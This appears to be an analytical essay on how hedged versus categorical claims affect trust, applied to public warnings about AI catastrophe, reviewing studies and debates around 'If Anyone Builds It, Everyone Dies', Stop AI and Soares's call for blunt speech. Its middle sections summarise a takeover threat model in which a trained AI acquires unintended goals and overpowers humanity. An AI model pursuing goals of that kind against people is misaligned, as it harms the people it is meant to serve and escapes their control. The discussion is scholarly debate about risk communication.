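- Deficient uncertainty is a known gap in knowledge, such as a study with too few patients. Admitting it often does no harm and sometimes helps.
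- Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among experts or between findings. Audiences often react badly to it.

The evidence on admitting known gaps is mixed. In an experiment with news stories about cancer research, readers trusted scientists more when they admitted the limits of their own studies. A repeat with people recruited in shopping malls found a benefit for the journalists but not the scientists. In a German study, a scientist lost trust by saying that an estimate of how many people develop long COVID was "of limited significance", a hedge strong enough to make readers wonder why the scientist had mentioned the number. Colloquial hedges such as "sort of" also lowered some readers' opinion of a speaker, while "may" did not.

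Disagreement does more consistent damage. Conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer lowered trust in scientists, and lowered it more when researchers or findings disagreed than when a single source changed its advice. Someone who gives a careful probability of AI catastrophe can't stop other experts from publicly giving very different ones. Making a categorical claim instead wouldn't remove the disagreement, and might make it more obvious.

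Telling people that evidence is weak can also reduce their trust more than giving a range does. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, told people in the UK what share of those who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. In three studies with 6,489 participants, some were also told that the evidence behind the figure was of high, low or unknown quality. People trusted the figure less, and were less inclined to use it, when told the quality was low or unknown. Adding a reason, either a shortage of data or disagreement among experts, made no difference. People told that the evidence was of high quality reacted much like those told nothing about its quality.

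So listeners appear to trust a number unless the speaker casts doubt on it. A speaker who says "the chance is 20%" may get more trust than one who says "the chance is 20%, but the evidence is thin", even if both know equally little. This gives speakers a reason to leave out the caveat, and a precise-looking probability can therefore mislead as a flat claim can, though to a lesser degree.

Speakers who admit uncertainty may lose less trust later if their claim turns out to be wrong. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which people read an official message about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, stated with either certainty or uncertainty. When they learned that the vaccine worked less well than the official had said, trust fell in both groups, but it fell less among those who read the uncertain message. This matches the experiments on witnesses and advisers. Gretton and Mastroianni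 know of no research on what happens when a speaker admits uncertainty repeatedly over a long period, which is the position of anyone who campaigns for years on AI risk.

### Does the listener blame the speaker or the world?

A listener who hears "there is a 70% chance" could take it as a fact about an unpredictable world or as a sign that the speaker doesn't know enough. Psychologists and philosophers call uncertainty that comes from chance aleatory, and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge epistemic. *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty* illustrates the difference with a bingo player who needs one more number and a juror who has heard evidence on both sides. The bingo number hasn't been drawn yet, while the defendant is already guilty or innocent and the juror doesn't know which.

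Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, proposed that listeners make this distinction and that it explains some of the conflicting results. In one study, 199 participants considered two basketball games between the same teams, one that had finished three days earlier and one that would start that night. For each game, they rated five people whose answers for the total points ranged from exactly 203 to "140 to 260". Participants preferred narrower answers for the finished game, but ranges that were neither very narrow nor very wide for the coming one.

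Another of their studies asked 299 people to compare a financial adviser who predicted that an investment would grow to $6,000 with one who predicted $5,000 to $7,000. The more people saw the outcome as random, the more they favoured the range. The same pattern appeared with builders' bids and climate projections, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.43. To test whether these beliefs caused the preference, the researchers changed how people saw the uncertainty, for example by altering a graph of a share's performance. This shifted preferences modestly in the expected direction.

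Woo found weaker signs of the distinction. Across five experiments, people paid little attention to whether an adviser's wording suited the type of uncertainty. The two sets of results may be compatible. People can easily see that a finished game has a score and a future game doesn't, but they may miss the same difference when only a speaker's choice of words conveys it. If so, a speaker who wants listeners to attribute the uncertainty to the world should explain why nobody could know the answer, rather than rely on phrasing.

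This explanation would be hard to give for AI, because both types of uncertainty are present. Nobody can observe the effects of a superintelligence that does not exist, and the outcome will partly depend on decisions people have not yet made. But researchers could learn more about how AI systems behave. Listeners who think experts ought to know by now will hear a probability as an admission of ignorance, while those who think the future is open will hear a flat claim as bluster.

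### Why an expert hides ignorance

If some listeners treat doubt as ignorance, experts who care about their reputations have a reason to hide their doubts. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) analyses this with a game-theoretic model. It quotes the basketball executive Daryl Morey, who recalled being told in a job interview at the consulting firm McKinsey that he was not certain enough in his opinions.

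In the model, a decision-maker asks an expert a question with two possible answers. The expert may be competent or incompetent, and the question may be answerable or not. A competent expert knows the answer to any answerable question and recognises an unanswerable one. An incompetent expert never knows the answer and cannot tell whether anyone could. In the basic version, experts care only about seeming competent.

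An invented example shows the temptation. Suppose 100 experts each face one question. Half of the experts are competent, 40% of the questions are answerable, and a guess is right half the time. Then 20 competent experts know their answers. The other 80 experts don't: 30 are competent but have unanswerable questions, and 50 are incompetent. If all 80 say "I don't know", the listener should give each of them a 30 in 80, or 37.5%, chance of being competent.

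Now suppose one of the 80 guesses instead. If he is right, he looks exactly like the 20 who knew, so the listener is certain that he is competent. If he is wrong, the listener learns that he didn't know. In the model, the listener then puts the chance that he is competent at 37.5%, because competent and incompetent experts who don't know are equally tempted to guess. Guessing therefore gives him an average of about 69%, compared with 37.5% for admitting he doesn't know. Even if a wrong guess ruined his reputation completely, the average would still be 50%. This is why Backus and Little conclude that checking whether experts were right is never enough, by itself, to make all of them admit ignorance when only reputation is at stake.

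A different check can work if the listener later learns both the right answer and whether the question was answerable. The listener then knows that an expert who gave a definite answer to an unanswerable question is incompetent. The table shows the results with the same numbers.

| What the listener later learns | Expert who doesn't know | Reputation after "I don't know" | Average reputation after a guess |
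|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Competent or incompetent | 37.5% | 69% |
| The right answer and whether the question was answerable | Competent | 50% | 0% |
| The right answer and whether the question was answerable | Incompetent | 30% | 20% |

With both checks, even the incompetent expert does better by admitting ignorance. He keeps a 50% reputation if the question turns out to be unanswerable, which happens 60% of the time. A guess helps him only if the question is answerable and he guesses right, which happens 20% of the time. He might prefer to guess if the numbers were different, for instance if most questions were answerable.

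Backus and Little suggest that other experts could do this checking, since they can often judge whether a question is answerable without answering it. Ordinary people reacted to the same kind of information when they lost trust in Pozzi and Mazzarella's lucky witness. In the version of the model where nobody checks and experts care only about reputation, what experts say conveys no information.

The model simplifies by giving each expert either full knowledge or none. No expert in it has evidence that makes an answer 70% likely, so it is better at explaining why people hide ignorance than why they round a probability up to a certainty. Its experts also don't give percentages. A percentage may let a speaker admit that the outcome is uncertain while still appearing to know something about it, and Gaertig and Simmons's participants seemed to accept advice in that form.

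### Small chances of extreme harm

A percentage may not protect a speaker's credibility in the same way when it concerns an event with no precedent. Gaertig and Simmons took their probabilities and intervals mostly from betting markets, past results and statistical models, and van der Bles and colleagues used official statistics and scientific measurements. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can point to many similar days, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. These studies do not show whether listeners would take "10%" as the considered judgement of someone who has studied the matter or as "I'm not sure" with a number attached.

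The hedged forecasts in the sports examples also favored the same outcome as the flat ones. Someone told that the Cubs have a 57% chance of winning would bet on them, as would someone told flatly that they will win. But "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone" implies that it probably won't, the opposite of "AI will kill everyone." Listeners might find the 10% speaker perfectly competent and still expect no catastrophe.

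The warning may still work, since people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. A 10% chance of everyone dying is a strong reason for precautions. But the sports and COVID-19 studies rewarded accurate predictions, and the studies of public statements mostly measured trust. They did not test what people would give up to avoid an unlikely disaster, so they don't show whether a small probability would persuade anyone to act.

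*Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* cites work in which people supported action against climate change more when the uncertainty was about how soon the harm would come than when it was about whether it would come. Campaigners who applied this to AI by saying that a catastrophe is certain and only its date is unknown would still be making a categorical claim about the outcome, which is honest only if the evidence supports certainty.

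It is also unclear how well listeners would distinguish one small probability from another. Van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the range around an unemployment figure, which barely changed how uncertain readers thought the figure was. They suggest that readers could not tell whether a range was large or small without more context. Few people have any context for the probability of human extinction, so warnings of a 1% and a 10% chance might affect them about equally.

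## Categorical and hedged claims about AI catastrophe

People who warn about AI catastrophe may say it will happen, give a percentage, attach a condition, give a date, or make no prediction and instead say what governments should do. These choices affect how sure the speaker sounds and what would show the claim to be false.

### Five kinds of claim

The examples in the table come from four sources. Stop AI is a protest group that wants a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded. Evan Hubinger is a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit that published a statement on extinction risk in 2023.

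| Kind of claim | Example | How sure it sounds | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional categorical claim | "AI Will Kill Us All" (Stop AI) | Completely sure | AI never kills everyone |
| Conditional categorical claim | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Completely sure of what follows if someone builds it | Someone builds it and people survive |
| Dated forecast | Extinction "in 1-3 years" without a ban (Stop AI) | Sure of the outcome and the timing | Three years pass without a ban and people survive |
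| Numerical probability | More than 10% within ten years (Hubinger) | Unsure of the outcome, sure that the risk is large | No single outcome |
| Statement of priority | Reducing extinction risk should be a global priority (Center for AI Safety) | Sure what to do, silent on the odds | No event, though the advice would be bad if the risk were negligible |

Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by a critic of Stop AI, lists the group's slogans. "AI Will Kill Us All" has no date, so no number of safe years can refute it. Taken literally, it also makes protest pointless, so a sympathetic listener has to add "unless we stop it". A Stop AI (2025) press release includes that condition: "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" The group's co-founder Sam Kirchner was more cautious at a protest covered in Campbell's (2025) *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction'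 with AI's increasing intelligence*, saying that losing control of such AI "will very likely cause human extinction".

The dated forecast comes from Stop AI, which, according to City Journal, wrote on its website that it wanted a ban "to prevent human extinction in 1-3 years". If the period began in late 2025, when the group was in the news, it will end in late 2028. A date makes a claim easier to check only if the rest of the claim is firm. In *The anti-AI uprising is here*, Bright (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, as saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If everyone is alive in 2030, Coxon will not have been wrong, because he was only reporting that developers believe it could happen.

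Hubinger's estimate followed Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a campaign page, quotes his words as "I personally think it is >10%". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the "more than" in its headline. Maxwell (2026) dropped it in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, though the article also gives Hubinger's view that current risks are low. Dropping "more than" changes the claim, because "more than 10%" is a minimum that someone could state whether they thought the chance was 12% or 60%.

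A number can also sound nearly as certain as a flat claim. A Stop AI event page cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as putting the risk of extinction at 99.99%, which leaves a one in 10,000 chance of survival.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement put extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of leading figures in AI signed it, including Yudkowsky and Soares, according to the publisher's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Schweitzer Online. Signing commits a person to the view that the risk deserves attention, but not to any estimate of its size. People who put the risk at 1% and at 99% could both sign in good conscience, so a listener can infer little from a signature about how worried the signer is.

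### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares's title is the hardest of these claims to assess, because they argue for it at length and qualify it in the text. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews the book and sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies will build superintelligence at some point. Their executives plan to, they stand to make large profits, AI could speed up its own development, and no law of physics forbids it.
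2. Engineers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read in those numbers what it will do next.
3. Training a system to succeed also trains it to act as if it wants things, as a chess program acts as if it wants to keep its queen. Its goals may differ from those its makers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and the result was people who crave ice cream.
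4. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people, and would defeat them as easily as a modern army would defeat cavalry from 1825.
5. Engineers would have only one chance to get its goals right, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not forecast when superintelligence will arrive, but they conclude that governments should agree by treaty to stop all work that could lead to it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they make "one easy call" about an otherwise unpredictable technology, which is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

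### The narrow claim and the broad one

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on its face covers every superintelligence that anyone will ever build. In the book's thesis sentence, they limit the prediction to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

In *The title is reasonable* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon defends the book on the narrow reading and lists several hopes that a person can hold while accepting the thesis. For example, researchers might learn to predict how an AI will behave before they train it, or a careful company might stop before it built something it could not handle. Neither would make superintelligence built by today's methods any safer. Raemon therefore suspects that many people who reject the title do not disagree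 with what the book claims.

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are partly to blame for the confusion. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), his review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he recommends it to general readers and sympathises with the narrow claim, but complains that they "also frequently state or imply the uncaveated title".

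Shlegeris argues that getting from the narrow claim to the broad one takes another premise. One possible premise is that the world will look much as it does today when superintelligence arrives. He doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares believe this, since they give no date. The other is that even if the world looks very different by then, with decades more experience and powerful AI systems to help researchers, the odds will be no better. Shlegeris thinks they believe this, though they say almost nothing about it in the book, and he disagrees with it.

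Invented numbers show how much depends on this premise. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that superintelligence built by today's methods would kill everyone. She thinks there is an even chance that methods and understanding will have changed greatly by the time someone builds it, and in that case she puts the risk at 30%. Her probability for the broad claim is then

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30% = 62.5%

She accepts the narrow claim almost completely, yet gives the broad one not much better than even odds.

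One commenter on the review defended the authors' pessimism about using AI to help with alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. The commenter agreed that alignment research is at the stage of alchemy, and argued that relying on AI to speed it up would mean going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. People who hear of such a plan, the commenter said, should be very worried. This is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but a weaker reason to be almost certain that it would fail.

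Published reactions often lose the authors' qualification:

- According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, the authors believe that research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone.
- The podcast host in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* takes the message to be that our current path "will almost certainly" end the species.
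- Fortune (2026) quotes the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who also wrote the Techdirt article, as saying that Yudkowsky keeps insisting extinction "is imminent". The book gives no date.

Three commentators, two of them critics, can't show what most readers take from the book. But the broad reading is easy to reach. The subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, is also unqualified, and many more people will see the cover than read the thesis sentence. Kraus also quotes the authors' view that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", which makes the word "if" much less reassuring.

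### Why the authors are nearly certain

Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, but adds that the book's title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". It compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A doctor might conceivably save the friend, but nobody would expect the person shouting to mention it. Soares used a milder phrase on the podcast Clearer Thinking. When the host summed up his view as saying that powerful AI might kill us, Soares replied that it was a bit more than "might", because if AI doesn't care about us "we tend to die as a side effect".

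The comparison with poison explains the tone better than it justifies the confidence. A friend can trust the shouted warning because poison has killed many people, but nobody has experience of superintelligence. Some listeners will also miss that the title is this kind of warning. The Reason review quotes the authors as writing "We do not mean that as hyperbole", and a reader who remembers that line could easily conclude that they claim to be certain.

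They are confident partly because they offer several arguments for the same conclusion. As Raemon describes the book, a reader who rejects three of its four reasons for expecting an AI to want everyone dead still has to answer the fourth. If the four arguments were independent and each had a 50% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be 94%. But if they all rested on a shared assumption, such as that training an AI resembles natural selection, they would tend to fail together, and that chance could be close to 50%.

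Another reason is MIRI's experience. Online material that Raemon quotes describes workshops on how to build an AI that would let people correct its mistakes. The participants included a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but none of them found a really good idea. The material acknowledges that humanity has put far more effort into string theory than into this problem. The failure of a few workshops suggests that the problem is hard, but it is little evidence of what a large, well-funded effort could do.

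Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that ignorance should pull an estimate towards 50%. A lottery player doesn't have an even chance just because she will either win or lose. If nearly every way of building a superintelligence ends in disaster, being unsure which way people will choose offers little hope. But a lottery player can find out how many tickets exist, whereas critics dispute whether nearly all the AIs that people might build would be dangerous. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier points out that today's most capable systems learn from human writing, and that when they have harmed people, their motives have not been especially alien.

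The argument for near-certain catastrophe also requires several things to be true at once. Kraus identifies three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overpowering humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. If someone gives the pessimistic answer to each question a 90% chance, assuming the pessimistic answers before it are right, the chance that all three are right is 73%. To be 99.5% sure of all three, they would have to be about 99.8% sure of each.

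Collier and Kraus both doubt the claim that engineers will have only one chance. Collier thinks it depends on a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from AI that is less able than people to AI that is far more able. If progress were gradual, researchers could learn from their mistakes. She complains that the book gives the idea two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff, but this did not persuade her. According to Kraus, the book answers the case for gradual testing by arguing that an AI weak enough to test safely differs in kind from one that could kill everyone. It compares relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Kraus objects that the book never makes clear why the difference would be so sharp.

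Even someone who expects AI to take over may doubt that everyone would die. Shlegeris thinks it is unclear whether a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone while taking over. When writing for a broad audience, Soares is willing to count some strange outcomes as death, such as an AI changing people as much as breeding changed wolves into dogs. So he and a literal-minded reader could disagree about whether the title of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had come true.

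### Is the title overconfident?

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, can be honest and still overconfident. Raemon separates the complaint that they exaggerated from the complaint that they are too sure, and answers the first by pointing to years of consistent writing as proof that they believe the title. Someone who is 99.5% sure and leaves out the number overstates their confidence by only half a percentage point. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that someone "just has to say what's actually happening".

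Raemon is less certain than the authors, who have been accused of overconfidence, but thinks they made no obvious mistakes in reasoning. Raemon compares their claim to an imagined 1950s book called "Nuclear War Would Kill Us All". Its claim would probably have been wrong but not unreasonable, especially if the book had acknowledged that a war which spared some people would still wreck civilisation. Raemon has more sympathy for people who worry that the most extreme version of the argument gets the most attention, and suggests that anyone who believes "everyone probably dies but it's hard to know" should argue for that in public.

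One AI researcher who replied to Raemon agreed that the authors had acted reasonably given their beliefs, but thought those beliefs far too confident. The researcher argued that, on a question this unfamiliar, a chance of survival below 2% is very hard to defend to a thoughtful reader, while a risk above 20% is much easier to defend and would justify many of the same actions.

Probability theory supports the point that hedged claims are easier to defend than categorical ones. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. To raise that to 20%, she needs evidence that is nearly five times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. To reach 98%, she needs evidence more than 900 times as likely. A persuasive book by two sincere experts might justify the smaller step. It can hardly justify the larger one, because sincere experts have often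 written persuasive books about dangers that turned out smaller than they feared.

Whether the lower figure would justify the same policies depends on the policy. Shlegeris would fully support the weaker claim that it is unclear whether humanity will survive, that AI developers should have to show that the risk of extinction is extremely low, and that they are not on track to do so. This weaker claim would be enough to support strict safety tests and better security. Yudkowsky and Soares want much more. Collier reports that this includes international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024. Shlegeris thinks incremental measures are more promising.

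That disagreement is partly about whether such measures work. Suppose the risk is 20% and better safety research would halve it. That research would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and stopping all development is only one option among several. If the risk is 98% and no amount of research would bring it below 95%, stopping is the only option that helps much. So two people could agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about a ban, if only one of them thought safety research would work. Raemon argues that, since a global halt would take years to arrange, there is no reason to wait before campaigning for one.

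A further objection, which some of the book's defenders share, is that a newcomer shouldn't finish it as sure as Yudkowsky and Soares are. Their confidence rests on far more than they could fit into one short book, because Yudkowsky has worked on the subject since 2000 and Soares joined him in 2014. Other researchers have known the same arguments for years and remain much less sure, and a newcomer has no good way to tell who is right.

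One critic suggested that the introduction should have warned readers that the book contains only the basic case and can't fully explain the authors' near-certainty. Raemon also thinks the book should at least have mentioned MIRI's failed attempts, to give readers some idea of where the confidence comes from. A defender replied that the authors were arguing that everyone would die, not telling readers to be more than 90% sure of it. That distinction is more useful to readers who weigh the arguments for themselves than to those who rely on the confidence heuristic, who treat the authors' certainty as a large part of the evidence.

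## Would categorical claims about AI catastrophe persuade more people?

Even someone who doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares should be so certain might think that certainty is good campaigning. The argument for that view has three steps:

1. Audiences follow speakers who sound confident.
2. They do so when the subject is AI catastrophe, as well as in the laboratory.
3. They hear a hedged claim as a sign that the speaker has doubts.

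If all three are true, "AI will kill us all" should persuade more people than "there is a 20% chance that AI will kill us all".

### Do audiences follow confident speakers?

The experiments mostly support this step, though the effect ranged from large in Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing task to small in the restaurant recommendation.

Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe an experiment in which observers bet money on which of two groups would do better on a maths quiz. The observers knew that researchers had randomly chosen which group to make confident and which to make unconfident. They still bet on the confident group, and lost money because the groups did about equally well. They may have expected confidence to improve people's scores, rather than taking it as a sign of knowledge.

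Confidence may also work differently when the news is bad. Moore and Bazerman cite a study of US presidential elections in which the more optimistic candidate won nine times out of ten. Voters may have liked candidates who had good reason to be optimistic, such as presidents seeking re-election in a strong economy. But the study is a reason to be cautious about applying evidence on confident politicians, who usually promise that things will go well, to campaigners who predict extinction.

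Dire warnings can still win cooperation. Moore and Bazerman praise Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, who told the public in March 2020 to stay home and save lives, adding, "It's that simple." She was blunt mainly about what people should do, and they could do it the next day. Her instructions also had legal force. A campaigner who says that AI will kill everyone cannot legally compel anyone to act, and few listeners can do much about the danger by themselves.

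### Soares's case for courage

The best-known argument for blunt warnings comes from Soares (2025), who co-wrote the book. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* urges people who worry about AI to say what they believe "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. His main reason is that people are good at reading social cues. Listeners tend to treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if speakers seem ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if speakers treat it as an obvious and serious threat.

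Listeners may use a speaker's confidence to judge whether a belief is respectable as well as whether it is true. Someone who already worries about AI may stay quiet until another person shows that it is safe to speak. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. In reply, the official expressed worry about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

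Soares also thinks that mild proposals make listeners suspicious. His example is SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He asks why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would ask for annual reports. Soares had advised the bill's authors to be much more explicit about extinction. Senator Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance later described AI regulation as a threat to new companies and to American competition with China, which Soares took as a sign that politicians had missed the point.

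His main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before it came out. He and Yudkowsky sent it to people in several groups and asked for endorsements:

| Whom they approached | Response |
|---|---|
| National security professionals (about seven) | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time |
| People they could reach through a slight personal connection | Almost all thought the issue important, and most endorsed the book |
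| Famous people, by unsolicited email | Few replied |
| Media personalities | Many did not endorse books, but many of those offered an interview |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised the book in private |

Soares lists these responses so that readers can see how selective the evidence is. Praise from five out of seven people is impressive for a book with such a title, and it counts against the idea that serious people won't listen to anyone who talks about extinction. But seven is so few that, even if they were a random sample of national security professionals, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would praise the book would run from about 29% to 96%.

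A bigger problem is that Soares doesn't know how seven similar people would have reacted to a book called "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone May Die", so he can't tell whether the blunt wording helped. These readers also had a whole book's argument to consider, while most people see only a title or a headline. And someone can praise a book for raising an important issue without agreeing with its thesis. The reactions Soares describes range from thinking that people should discuss the issue to "holy shit".

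The groups that mostly declined also matter to a campaign, because elected officials make the laws and people who work in AI know the technology. When Soares wrote, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately had endorsed it publicly. A blunt message may persuade politicians without making them willing to repeat it, and a treaty needs politicians who will defend it in public.

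### What his critics dispute

Soares admits that political events are hard to interpret. A friend who helped write SB 1047 thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial, and that stronger language would have made things worse. Soares thought it failed because its language was too weak, but he concedes that the veto fitted both views. The friend later said the endorsements were slightly changing their picture of what people in Washington would accept, but added that boldness working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

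One critic who replied to the post asked whose mind a stronger bill would have changed, since AI companies and investors had lobbied against even the weak one. Soares answered that he had no strong view on whether a stronger bill would have been more likely to pass. He recalled originally thinking it would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation.

The same critic argued that politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place in late 2024, before some of the advances that drew Washington's attention. He also credited people who had spent years explaining the danger bluntly. Both causes could have contributed, and anecdotes aren't enough to tell how much each one did.

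The critic also said that the dinner showed which beliefs people accept, not how to express them. This seems right, because the guests never raised superintelligence. The story is evidence for raising it, but it does not show whether the official would have preferred to hear "it will kill us" or "it could kill us".

One former organiser's experience supports Soares on what to talk about. This person spent about a year at PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, and at first hoped to recruit people through other complaints about AI and introduce extinction later. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group of 80,000 people, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. The former organiser now thinks the threat of extinction should be at the centre of everything PauseAI does. One failed campaign is weak evidence, but it suggests that safer topics are not always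 more persuasive.

### Bold claims and certain claims

Soares advises courage in what speakers say, which is easy to mistake for a defence of categorical claims. He says in a footnote that by cowardice he means "the content, not the tone or demeanor", and that perceived arrogance and overconfidence can annoy people and cause a backlash. A speaker can tell a senator that he need not agree, offer to explain the reasons another time, and still be courageous in Soares's sense.

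In the discussion below the post, he gives three examples of courageous statements. The first is that the race towards superintelligence is "ridiculously risky" and should not happen. The second is that the risk is not tiny and that "on my model, this is your most likely cause of death". In the third, someone building superintelligence admits that ideally every AI company would shut down. None of these is a categorical prediction of extinction. The second is hedged, because it gives a likelihood based on the speaker's own model, but it still sounds alarming.

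Soares objects to a different sort of hedge. He thinks people who worry about AI get caught up in disputing whether the chance of catastrophe is about 25% or more than 90%. When an official asks how bad things look, they sound "wobbly" because they are thinking about that dispute, although they are quite sure the race is reckless. He wants them to start with what they are sure of. This fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that advisers lose credibility by sounding unsure of themselves but generally not by giving a probability.

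Shlegeris, who was critical of the book's title, agrees that speakers should not seem ashamed. But he thinks it is "generally a mistake" to act as if a belief is obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid or doesn't know how many people disagree. They also lose an easy opportunity to say that it isn't obvious and ask for reasons. Shlegeris tries to signal which claims are easier to accept, for example by presenting "AI is a huge deal" as simpler than the claim that an AI might want to take what people have. He admits making this mistake himself in a talk that a blogger criticised.

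Soares accepted much of this. He said that speakers should consider what their listeners believe and should never pretend to find something obvious. He said he had meant that building superintelligence with little idea of how it works is obviously reckless, and that speakers should say so without embarrassment.

Another commenter pointed out that even "this should stop" can claim too much. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may think that a badly designed halt would make things worse, and so can't honestly demand a halt without saying what kind. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists who confidently said that the Shah's regime had to end. They were right in a sense, but what replaced it was very different from what they wanted. So speakers who switch from predictions to demands still need to be confident about the effects of what they demand.

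In a further reply, a commenter pointed out that Soares's courageous examples use "I", while his cowardly ones include phrases such as "we can all agree". The commenter thought the first kind leaves listeners free to disagree and the second pressures them. Pulford and her colleagues suspected that some participants in their deception game resisted persuasion because it threatened their freedom. If some people do react this way, "I think this will probably kill us" may meet less resistance than "this will kill us" and still sound nearly as worried.

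### When listeners suspect the speaker's motives

The confidence heuristic is most reliable when speakers and listeners want the same thing. Advisers in laboratory experiments rarely have anything to sell, but people who warn about AI often work for AI companies, and critics accuse them of advertising. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's estimate as either a public relations disaster or deliberate "fear marketing" by Anthropic. The company was weeks away from a stock market listing that could have valued it at $2 trillion.

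The AI critic Gary Marcus makes a related charge in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger truthfully reported what people at their companies believe, but argues that a decade of warnings has made those companies richer, because each new alarm attracts billions from investors. Investors have had many other reasons to fund AI, so he may exaggerate the effect of the warnings. Still, a warning could be believed and backfire, because a listener who hears that AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everyone might conclude that it would be a good investment.

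An invented example shows how much suspicion can weaken a flat claim. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that sincere experts would say "AI will kill us all" 80% of the time if it is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. If the listener thinks all the speakers are sincere, hearing one make the claim should raise the estimate from 10% to 64%. If the listener instead thinks half of them would make the claim either way because it benefits them, the estimate should rise only to 16%. Sounding surer doesn't help, because the insincere speakers sound just as sure.

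Speakers can reduce suspicion by giving something up. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic when he wrote that the developers' fear was "not a marketing stunt", which makes it harder to argue that he was advertising for the company. But listeners who doubt a speaker's motives can usually find another motive to suspect. Marcus reports that people spread lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and accused him, without real evidence, of being a Democratic operative.

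Hedging does not remove suspicion either, since Hubinger's estimate was hedged and drew the same accusation. Suspected motives give us less reason to expect confidence to persuade people as much as it does in laboratory studies, but they do not show that a probability would persuade suspicious listeners better than a categorical claim.

### When opponents sound just as confident

Advisers in most experiments have no opponent, or one who sounds less sure, whereas public speakers on AI face opponents who sound just as sure. The title of Marcus's article is a flat denial, and he tells readers that they don't need to worry about extinction by 2030. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99.99% chance of doom alongside the view of Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

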